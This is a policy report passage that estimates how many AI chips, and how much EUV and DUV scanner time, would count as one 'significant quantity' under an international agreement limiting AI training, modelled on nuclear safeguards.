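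Breakout time ends when the state has enough enriched gas for a weapon, so it also excludes the time needed to turn the gas into metal and assemble a device. The Arms Control Association reports that former American officials estimated this later work would take about a year.

The SWU's most important limitation for setting a cap is that the number needed to produce one SQ depends on the enrichment of the feed, even if the tails stay at 0.3%. At 1 SWU each per year, 5,060 centrifuges need more than a year to produce one SQ from natural uranium, about four months from 4.5% feed and nine days from 60% feed. A limit on centrifuges alone would not have guaranteed the one-year breakout time, so the Iran deal also had to limit the size and enrichment of the stockpile.

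## How many AI chips should count as one significant quantity?

The number depends on what an agreement forbids. If it forbids large training runs, negotiators can calculate how many chips the smallest forbidden run would take, much as the IAEA based its significant quantities on the material in a first simple bomb. That number is about 320 chips if the limit is set at a proposed treaty cap, and about 160,000 if it is set at the largest known run.

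### From a training limit to a number of chips

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, often abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their rated speed, known as the utilisation. To finish a run of a given size in a given time, a violator needs

chips = operations / (rated speed × utilisation × time)

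An Nvidia H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10¹⁵. The calculations here are this report's own and assume 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. One H100 then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing three possible limits by that figure gives three cases, which later sections also use:

- **Small case:** 10²⁴ operations, or about 320 chips. This is the cap on training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.
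- **Middle case:** 10²⁶ operations, or about 32,000 chips. The largest training runs have probably passed this size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- **Large case:** 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 160,000 chips. This is the estimate by Epoch AI for xAI's model Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run.

Developers may already have exceeded the large case without disclosing it. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would raise the number of chips from 160,000 to about 800,000.

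All three cases are small compared with the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The middle case is about 0.2% of that, and the small case about 0.002%. New production is also large. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

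The results are sensitive to the assumptions. A violator can wait longer than 90 days, or train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. For the middle case, the differences add up to a factor of ten:

| Number format and utilisation | Chips for 90 days | Chips for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 8-bit, 50% | 13,000 | 3,200 |

The nuclear value does not depend on time in this way, because a state that waits a year still needs the same mass of uranium for its bomb. Choosing 90 days assumes that a violator is in a hurry, perhaps because it expects inspectors to notice. If negotiators instead assume a patient and skilled violator, as the critics of the 25 kg value wanted the IAEA to do, they should plan around the lower numbers.

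### The numbers drafters have used

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². States would also have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by calculating how long that many chips would take to reach the two training thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic", 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one by accident. They also considered how hard chips are to find. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult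 below 100.

The 16-chip limit is a threshold for declaring clusters, not a significant quantity. A hidden cluster of 17 chips would break the rule without bringing its owner close to a forbidden training run. Under the 90-day assumptions, a violator would need twenty 16-chip clusters working together to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft tries to prevent such combinations by treating chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, even at different sites.

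A violator could also use less computing by starting from an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these are free to download. The draft therefore sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations for further training of models that predate the agreement. A violator could reach this cap in 90 days with 32 H100s. If negotiators used this as their reference violation, the significant quantity would be a tenth of the small case.

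One critic has argued in print that the 16-chip limit is too low. The critic assumed that the run to prevent would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations and calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to complete it. Even if better methods cut the requirement tenfold, 64 chips would need about 50 years, so the critic suggested allowing 64. The drafters replied that the disagreement comes largely from whether the run to prevent is set at 10²⁴ or 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The critic's tenfold allowance for better methods is also small. If methods improve threefold a year, they will use it up in about two years, so the argument for 64 chips works only if the agreement's ban on AI research holds.

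The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain their choice of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous model, so they set the limit below what was used to train strong models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. They also wanted a margin for the one or two years of progress they expected before the agreement took effect. They acknowledge that a higher limit would be easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but they gave this little weight. The small case is therefore based on caution about what models might do. Inspectors may be unable to find a violation of that size, and the middle case is closer to what they could find.

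Export controls are another source of numbers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's now-defunct *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have limited most countries to 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has 15,824 of these units, so the allocation equals about 50,000 H100s. Countries that gave the US government certain assurances could have received up to twice as much. A company could also have imported 26.9 million units a year, or 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence.

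These limits were meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries and to preserve the American lead, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They set how many chips a country could openly buy, not how many it could hide before inspectors should notice. The table compares these limits with the other numbers by how much the chips could compute in 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

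| H100-equivalents | Purpose | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest undeclared cluster in the draft agreement | 5 × 10²² |
| 1,700 | Yearly imports per company without a licence, US rule | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Serious violation in Baker's estimate of inspection costs | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | Allocation per country for 2025 to 2027, US rule | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

American officials were willing to exempt up to 1,700 chips per company from licensing as a small order, which is five times the small case. CSIS doubted that the department could keep track of these orders, since a company that had used up its quota might buy through another company. Nineteen companies that each imported their full quota would together hold enough chips for the middle case.

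### What an accelerator-equivalent leaves out

Fabs make many kinds of AI chips, so a significant quantity needs a common measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the middle case of 32,000 H100-equivalents is about 14,000 TPUv7s. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it uses specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

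The American rule and the draft agreement instead use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The two methods usually agree, because a chip is usually about twice as fast on numbers half as long.

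They can differ for newer chips that manufacturers have optimised for very short numbers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated how much more AI computing power the United States would have than China from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The advantage was 21-fold or 49-fold, depending on whether IFP rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. An agreement that did not specify the format would leave room for a dispute over a factor of two. For training runs, the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by switching to shorter numbers.

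Operations per second also don't measure memory. A large model may not fit on a few fast chips with little memory, and running them for longer wouldn't help. Under the draft, a cluster therefore also counts as too large if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Eight chips with the H100's speed but twice its memory would reach that limit.

Networking matters most when a large model has to answer users quickly. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one model over 160 chips to serve its users. The work slows when data has to leave a chip, and slows further when it has to leave the rack, because data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and roughly a tenth of that between racks.

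Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that this produces a gap "on the order of 20x" between Blackwell and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. His figure is for two models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, producing 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Blackwell's rated speed is only two to three times Hopper's. Patel gave no measurements in the interview, and the gap may be much smaller at other speeds or for other models. If he is right, 1,600 Blackwell chips could replace 32,000 Hoppers for this use while counting as only 3,200 to 4,800 H100-equivalents.

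Rated speed is probably good enough for an agreement about training, because the limit is a number of operations. But rated speed is a poor guide to how many users a stock of chips can serve, or how many copies of a model it can run. Epoch AI has since introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips used to run models by memory and communication as well as speed.

### The number falls as methods improve

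A significant quantity meant to prevent a certain kind of model would have to fall as better methods and data reduce the computing needed to train such a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low end comes from a 2024 study of language models, and MIRI believes more recent data show a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own estimates by looking for later models that match an earlier leading model with less computing. The table applies the low estimate of 3-fold a year, and a faster rate of 6-fold a year, to the three cases over three years.

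| Case | Chips now | After three years at 3-fold a year | After three years at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 320 | 12 | 1 or 2 |
| Middle | 32,000 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Large | 160,000 | 6,000 | 740 |

At 3-fold a year, the small case would fall below the draft's 16-chip limit in less than three years, and the owner of a legal, undeclared cluster could then train the forbidden kind of model in 90 days. The middle case would fall to 1,000 chips in a little over three years, or in less than two at 6-fold. At that number, the drafters begin to doubt that anyone could find the chips. At 60-fold, the middle case would fall below one chip within three years, which is too fast for any count of chips to keep up with. *The Closing Window* warns that control through computing would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for instance if one consumer graphics chip were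 enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

AI algorithms may not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that past gains were concentrated in a few changes. At the scale of computing used in 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

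The gains from better methods also depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests the gain could be as little as 20-fold over the decade for small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Better methods may therefore help the owner of a small cluster less than the average rate suggests. But even the small case uses 100 million times as many operations as those runs, so the finding is weak evidence about hidden clusters of a few hundred chips.

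If algorithmic progress comes in jumps, inspectors may get little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing required 7.2-fold. A jump of that size would cut the middle case from 32,000 chips to about 4,500 as soon as a violator learned of the method. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips. If those restrictions worked, the significant quantity would fall slowly or not at all. However, compliance with them is harder to verify than a count of chips, because a new method is only information.

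### Running a model has no threshold

A state might use undeclared chips to run a model it already has (inference), for instance to carry out cyberattacks or do research. Unlike a training run, which produces a weaker model if it stops halfway, inference has no point of completion. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of the model, and no particular number of copies turns a harmless use into a dangerous one.

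The size of the smallest useful installation is a poor basis for a significant quantity. It depends on how many chips it takes to run one model efficiently, which has little to do with how many copies could cause serious harm. DeepSeek's 160 chips served a public product, so even the small case would be enough for two installations of that kind, if the chips were comparable.

A number for inference would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, but much of it remains when the chips stay the same. Patel points out that an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with the older, weaker GPT-4.

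The draft agreement largely avoids the problem by letting people keep using existing models and concentrating on preventing the training of dangerous ones, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Scher and colleagues concede that this works only if the agreement comes in time. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when run, an agreement would have to control both training and inference. Negotiators would then have to choose a number of copies, or an amount of work per day, and convert it into chips. The significant quantity would be entirely a political choice, because they could not calculate it from a forbidden training run.

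### A fixed number or a scheduled revision?

A fixed number is easier to negotiate and plan around. States would know what inspectors were looking for, and the inspectorate could train staff and buy instruments for a stable task. But suppose the parties fixed the middle case at 32,000 chips and training methods became three times as efficient each year. After three years, a violator who hid 32,000 chips could run 27 separate projects, each able to train the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, and inspectors would still count those chips as one significant quantity.

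If the parties instead divided the number by three every year, it would fall from 32,000 to about 10,700, then 3,600, then 1,200. Inspection would become more expensive, because Baker's formula for random checks implies about 27 times as many examinations after three years if the total stock of chips stayed the same. The parties could foresee this increase and agree on a budget for it at the start.

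If the number is revised only every few years, it will also be most out of date just before each revision. The inspectorate can allow for this by basing each new number on the progress expected by the end of the period. With revisions every two years, the middle case would start at about 3,600 chips if the parties expected 3-fold progress a year, or at 890 if they expected 6-fold.

They could also tie the number to measurements, so that it fell as training methods improved. The American export rule on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, had a limit that moved in the opposite direction. It exempted models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the limit would rise as published models improved. For chips, the technical body could run a standard test each year to measure how much computing the best known methods need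 to match a fixed reference model. Under the draft agreement, it would already see the code and data of every approved run above 10²² operations. The test would miss methods that a violator kept secret, so the parties would still need a safety margin.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto, so either could block a stricter limit and bring back the old one. Because the significant quantity is expected to fall, it should drop each year by an agreed factor unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged. The head of the technical body should keep the 30-day power for sudden jumps.

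## How much scanner work goes into one significant quantity of chips?

Printing 32,000 H100s, the middle of the three cases based on training limits, takes about 12,800 passes through an EUV scanner. One scanner running near its rated speed could do this in under three days. At the average pace that busy fabs seem to achieve, it would need about eight days. The small case of 320 chips takes no more than about two hours, and the large case of 160,000 takes two to six weeks.

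These results depend on how many exposures a scanner makes per hour and how many exposures a chip needs. Chipmakers' choices affect both numbers, and few figures for either are public. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

### From light to wafers per hour

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing laser pulses at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 of them a second according to Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026). Mirrors carry the light to the mask, which holds the circuit pattern, and from there to the wafer. The scanner exposes one field until it has delivered the dose (the light energy per square centimetre), moves to the next field, and swaps the wafer when all the fields are done:

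seconds per wafer = fields × (dose × field area / light power at the wafer + time to move to the next field) + time to swap wafers

Measuring the wafer adds no time, because the machine measures one wafer while it exposes another, as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a product page, explains.

ASML rates its scanners under fixed conditions: 96 full-size fields per wafer, a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023, *EUV Industrialization*, ASML slides). The 96 fields cover 824 cm² and a wafer is only 707 cm², so some of the fields must overhang the edge.

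A field of 8.58 cm² needs 257 mJ of light at this dose. ASML's main current model, the NXE:3800E, is rated at 220 wafers per hour, or one every 16.4 seconds. If exposure takes 60% of that time and movement the rest, each field takes about 0.1 seconds to expose, and about 2.5 W of light reaches the wafer. The source emits more than 500 W, but the mirrors and other parts absorb nearly all of it.

ASML's plans offer a rough check on the assumption that exposure takes up 60% of the time. The company wants to raise the power of its EUV light source from 600 to 1,000 W and reach about 330 wafers per hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). At 60%, the extra light alone would raise throughput from 220 wafers per hour to about 290. So either exposure takes up more than 60% of the time, or ASML also plans to move the wafers faster.

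A chipmaker does not have to use 30 mJ/cm². An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from a 193 nm DUV scanner, so the same dose delivers far fewer photons to each spot, and random variation in their number can spoil the smallest features. A higher dose reduces this problem but slows the scanner. With the 60% assumption, the effect is:

| Dose | NXE:3600D | NXE:3800E |
|---|---|---|
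| 30 mJ/cm² (ASML's rating) | 160 per hour | 220 per hour |
| 60 mJ/cm² | 100 per hour | 138 per hour |
| 90 mJ/cm² | 73 per hour | 100 per hour |

### Ratings that keep rising

The first EUV source for production delivered about 250 W, enough for about 125 wafers per hour (Bits&Chips, *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power*). The NXE:3800E arrived in 2024, rated at more than 195 wafers per hour (Tom's Hardware, *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*). By 2025 ASML was shipping it at 220 wafers per hour and had upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match, according to its *Strategic report*, though the chief executive gives the figure as 230 in the same report. The NXE:3800E is faster than the older model because it has a higher-power source, a new wafer handler and faster stages (ASML, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*).

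Most of the ratings and dates below come from the Tom's Hardware article *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. EXE models are High-NA machines, which have wider optics and print finer detail.

| Model | Years | Wafers per hour | Stated dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | From about 2021 | 160 | 30 mJ/cm² |
| NXE:3800E | From 2024 | 195 at launch, later 220 | 30 mJ/cm² |
| NXE:3800F | 2027–2028 | 260 | Not stated |
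| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 | Not stated |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 | Not stated |
| NXE:4600 | 2031 or later | 400 or more | Not stated |
| EXE:5000 | 2023–2024 | 110 (75 with stitching) | 50 mJ/cm² |
| EXE:5200B | 2025–2026 | 175 (135 with stitching) | 50 mJ/cm² |
| EXE:5200C | 2027–2028 | 190 (160 with stitching) | Not stated |
| EXE:5600 | 2032 or later | 250 or more | Not stated |

The roadmap shows throughput reaching 330 wafers per hour in 2032 or 2033, later than the 2030 date that Evertiq reports. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives a projection of 400 to 500 wafers per hour for later years.

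ASML states High-NA ratings at a higher dose, according to its *TWINSCAN EXE*, so they are not directly comparable with the others. High-NA machines also expose only half a normal field at a time. A large AI die does not fit in half a field, so the chipmaker would have to stitch it from two exposures, and the lower ratings in the table would apply. But Intel found that one High-NA exposure can replace three ordinary ones, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. At the rated speeds, three passes through an NXE:3800E take 49 seconds per wafer, compared with 27 seconds for one stitched pass through an EXE:5200B.

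High-NA hardly affects AI chips yet. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, plans to start using it in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Upgrades are a more immediate problem for an inspector, because a scanner's speed depends on more than its model. Live in the Future estimates that fitting an NXE:3600D with a newer source and stages would increase its throughput by 30 to 40%. If an agreement assigned each model a fixed rating, as the Iran deal did for the IR-1 centrifuge, a machine would need to be reassessed after every upgrade.

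The rating has to be reduced for downtime to get monthly output. At 90% availability, an NXE:3800E at its full rating would make

220 × 730 hours × 0.9 ≈ 145,000 exposures per month

Published figures sometimes omit this step. Tom's Hardware calculates that the NXE:3800F will add 21,600 exposures a month over the present model, a figure that assumes both machines run nonstop for 30 days. At 90% availability the gain would be about 19,400, and a higher dose would reduce it further.

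### What one chip needs

The number of EUV exposures per wafer has risen with each generation of chips. Live in the Future puts it at 10 to 14 for TSMC's 5 nm process and says that the version used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs a similar number. It gives about 15 for Samsung's 4 nm process. At 3 nm, Patel counts about 70 patterned layers, of which 20 use EUV, and Live in the Future also puts the number at around 20 or higher. Tom's Hardware describes EUV at 3 nm as confined to a handful of critical layers but gives no count.

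The H100 belongs to the 5 nm generation, so the calculations here use 12 exposures per wafer. Live in the Future gives no source for its range. An agreement could replace that range with the fab's process records, which list every exposure.

The number of chips per wafer depends mainly on the size of the die. A standard approximation for a round wafer of diameter d and a die of area S is

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

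The second term subtracts the dies lost at the edge. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies.

How many of them work is harder to establish, because chipmakers rarely publish yields. Live in the Future estimates about 30 good dies of this size per wafer, again without a source. That would be a yield of 46%. A common model, in which defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, gives a similar number:

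yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an assumed value), an 8 cm² die has a yield of 45%, which leaves 29 good dies. With half as many defects, the yield rises to 67%, or 44 dies, and with twice as many it drops to 20%, or 13 dies. The number of usable chips may be well above 30, because chipmakers can also sell some partly defective dies. An inspector who relied on this estimate could therefore underestimate how many chips a violator can produce.

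With 12 exposures and 30 good dies per wafer, one H100 needs 0.4 EUV exposures.

### The three cases in exposures and days

The table converts each case at two speeds. The higher speed, 200 exposures per hour, is close to ASML's ratings. The lower speed, 65 per hour, follows from Patel's estimate for Nvidia's next chips and is an average over all the hours in a year.

| Case | Chips | Wafers | EUV exposures | At 200 per hour | At 65 per hour |
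|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 320 | 11 | 130 | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Middle | 32,000 | 1,070 | 12,800 | 2.7 days | 8 days |
| Large | 160,000 | 5,330 | 64,000 | 13 days | 41 days |

One wafer, with 30 good dies, yields almost twice the 16 chips that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow in an undeclared cluster. The wafer needs about four minutes of scanner time at the higher speed. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold up to 25, so a full carrier would yield about 750 chips, more than twice the number in the small case. The wafers for the middle case would fill 43 carriers.

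These hours cover only the scanner's work. A violator would have to wait longer for finished chips, because a wafer goes through dozens of steps on other machines between one EUV exposure and the next. ASML says that turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. The scanner works on other wafers in the meantime, so a fab could spread the 12,800 exposures over several months and many scanners, using only a few minutes of each scanner's time per day.

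The count covers only the processor dies, not the memory chips mounted beside them.

### Why working scanners fall short of their ratings

In March 2026, Patel estimated that one gigawatt of data centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a scanner processes 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time, so supplying the gigawatt would take about three and a half scanners working for a year.

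Two million exposures divided among 3.5 scanners is about 570,000 per scanner per year, or 65 per hour around the clock. An NXE:3800E is rated at more than three times that. Patel gives no dose and says he ignores throughput improvements to keep the discussion simple, so part of the difference may come from applying an old figure to new machines.

Production data suggest that 65 exposures per hour is not too low. According to a chart by Maas and colleagues, ASML's production EUV scanners had exposed a total of 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. ASML had shipped 127 of these machines by the start of 2022 and 181 by the end, so the average machine made about 340,000 exposures that year, or 39 per hour. This average understates the rate of a working scanner, because some machines were still being installed and others were new to the fab.

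According to the same slides, 51 scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, an average of at least 57 per hour. Together they made at least 25.5 million of the year's 52 million exposures, so the other machines must have averaged far fewer. Patel's 570,000 is therefore plausible for a busy machine, though it may be somewhat low for the newest model.

Several causes could combine to produce the gap. Under the 60% assumption, doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² would cut 200 wafers per hour to 125, and 90% availability would reduce that to 112. The average would fall to 65 if the scanner spent only 58% of its available time on production wafers. Scanners wait for wafers when another machine in the fab is slow, and engineers also use them for test wafers and to repeat faulty exposures. This split is only an illustration, because neither the dose nor the idle time of any fab is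 public. The dose alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would have to be about 87 mJ/cm² to slow an NXE:3600D to 75 wafers per hour, and about 127 mJ/cm² for an NXE:3800E.

Some light is also lost between the source and the wafer. Tin from the source gradually dirties the collector, but ASML's rating assumes a clean one. Many chipmakers also protect the mask with a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off it. Tom's Hardware reports that current pellicles transmit over 90% of the light. The light passes through the pellicle twice, on the way to the mask and back, so the pellicle can absorb up to a fifth of it. Maas and colleagues do not mention a pellicle in their list of rating conditions.

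A scanner can run faster than the slow average. In February 2022, an NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day, which is 78% of what its rating implies. That June, a scanner of the same model averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. At 3,000 a day, one scanner would complete the middle case in just over four days.

An inspectorate would need both the rated speed and the average speed. The rated speed gives the most a state could have produced with a given number of scanners, so it is the right figure for ruling out a violation. The average speed is better for judging whether a fab's declared output is normal. A declaration of 65 exposures per hour from a machine rated at 220 would be ordinary, so an inspector could not treat the difference as evidence of undeclared production.

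Patel's estimate also gives a rough check on the number of wafers. A gigawatt of H100s is a million chips at about 1 kW each. They need 33,000 wafers, at 30 chips per wafer, and 400,000 EUV exposures. Patel's estimate for Rubin, which is made at 3 nm, is 55,000 wafers and 1.1 million exposures. Rubin's higher number of exposures per wafer accounts for a factor of 1.7 of the difference, and the larger number of wafers accounts for the rest. The two calculations at least agree on the order of magnitude.

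### Which input moves the result most

Scanner time depends far more on the size of the significant quantity than on anything about the scanner, and it grows 500-fold from the small case to the large one. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the middle case, which takes 64 hours with 12 exposures per wafer, 30 good dies per wafer and 200 exposures per hour.

| Input | Range | Scanner time |
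|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 320 to 160,000 | 0.6 to 320 hours |
| Exposures per hour | 220 down to 39 | 58 to 328 hours |
| Good dies per wafer | 52 down to 20 | 37 to 96 hours |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 10 to 20 | 53 to 107 hours |

Scanner speed has the widest range of the technical inputs, more than fivefold. Good dies per wafer vary by a factor of 2.6 (yields from about 30% to 80%), and exposures per wafer by a factor of two. The middle case takes 28 hours if every technical input is at its most favourable, and 34 days if every one is at its least favourable.

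The range for speed partly reflects a lack of public information. A fab knows the dose for every layer and logs every exposure, so inspectors with access to those records could narrow the range considerably. Yield would remain difficult to estimate, because the fab measures it after the wafers have left the scanner.

A violator could also hide some exposures by overstating the dose. Suppose a fab declares a dose of 60 mJ/cm² but uses 50. Under the 60% assumption, each wafer then takes an eighth less time. At an overall pace of 65 exposures per hour, one scanner could use the time saved to make about 80,000 undeclared exposures a year, enough for six middle cases, while its hours of operation still matched the declaration. The lower dose might reduce the yield, but a violator would probably accept that.

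Newer chips need more EUV exposures per wafer, 20 at 3 nm instead of 12, but each chip does more work. At equal yield, a 3 nm die must be at least 1.7 times as fast as an H100 for an accelerator-equivalent to take fewer exposures. Patel puts Rubin at roughly 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about five times the H100. Rubin has two large dies, so each would do the work of about 2.5 H100s. The middle case would then take about 8,500 exposures instead of 12,800. If this continues, a significant quantity fixed in accelerator-equivalents will take less scanner work with each generation of chips.

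Falling chip requirements would have a larger effect. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for three years, the middle case would take 480 exposures even on H100-type wafers, or about 2.4 hours at 200 exposures per hour.

### The world's EUV fleet

ASML does not publish the number of EUV scanners in use, but its shipments give an approximate total. It had shipped 190 production machines by the end of March 2023, according to Maas and colleagues. ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Tom's Hardware gives 16 for the first quarter of 2026 and 17 for the third. These total 315, excluding the last nine months of 2023 and the second quarter of 2026.

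The working fleet is smaller than the number shipped, because a new scanner takes months to install and some machines are used only for research. Few have probably been scrapped, since ASML says that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Patel estimates 250 to 300 EUV scanners, and Live in the Future estimates 280, plus or minus 10%.

With 300 scanners at 65 exposures per hour, the fleet makes about 19,500 exposures an hour and 171 million a year. Live in the Future estimates 392 million for its 280 machines because it assumes 200 wafers per hour for 7,000 hours a year. That speed is close to the rated speed, and the resulting output per machine is more than four times the 2022 average, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit than as a production forecast.

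At 19,500 exposures an hour, the whole fleet would complete the small case in about 24 seconds, the middle case in 39 minutes and the large case in a little over three hours. The middle case is less than one part in 13,000 of the fleet's annual exposures and only 2.2% of a single scanner's annual work.

The fleet is also growing quickly. ASML plans to make about 65 ordinary (low-NA) EUV scanners in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. Its planned capacity increases imply roughly 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. These 260 machines would nearly double the number in use, and each would be faster than most of those installed now. Patel expected about 700 scanners by the end of the decade. The same significant quantity would then be an even smaller fraction of world production.

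A significant quantity requires far fewer scanners than centrifuges. Under the Iran deal's limits, about 5,000 centrifuges would have needed roughly a year to produce one significant quantity. A single EUV scanner at 65 exposures per hour could print the processors for 44 significant quantities a year in the middle case, or nearly nine in the large case. It would need a full year for one only if the significant quantity were set at about 1.4 million H100s. Limiting the number of scanners can reduce a country's total output of AI chips, but a country with even one working EUV scanner, and the rest of a fab to go with it, would have enough EUV capacity to produce a significant quantity within weeks of scanner time.

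## How should deep-ultraviolet scanners and memory chips be counted?

A country can make AI chips without an EUV scanner. SMIC makes Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's, for the Chinese electronics company Huawei. It does this by exposing the finest layers several times on older DUV machines. Producing the same amount of computing power takes between 3 and 29 DUV exposures for each EUV exposure. DUV scanners should therefore be counted in the same system as EUV scanners, with a lower rating. Memory chips are made in different factories and need a separate number. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

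### Several exposures for one layer

The distance from one printed line to the next is the pitch. The smallest pitch that a scanner can print in a single exposure is

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and k depends on the process. Immersion DUV scanners, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, reach an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.28, close to the practical limit, their smallest pitch is 80 nm. An ordinary EUV scanner, with an aperture of 0.33, could reach 23 nm at the same k.

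SMIC's newest chips have patterns much finer than 80 nm. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes with its N+3 process. The three lowest wiring layers they measured had pitches of 32.5, 38 and 40 nm. Higher layers with pitches of 80 to 82 nm need only one exposure.

Chipmakers close this gap with multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches the pattern into the wafer, applies a new light-sensitive coating, and prints the lines in between. The self-aligned version needs fewer exposures. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the ridges, leaving two narrow lines of film per ridge. Repeating the film step doubles the number of lines again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting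 with ridges 128 nm apart and ending with lines 32 nm apart. Self-aligned patterning produces unbroken lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them where the circuit requires gaps.

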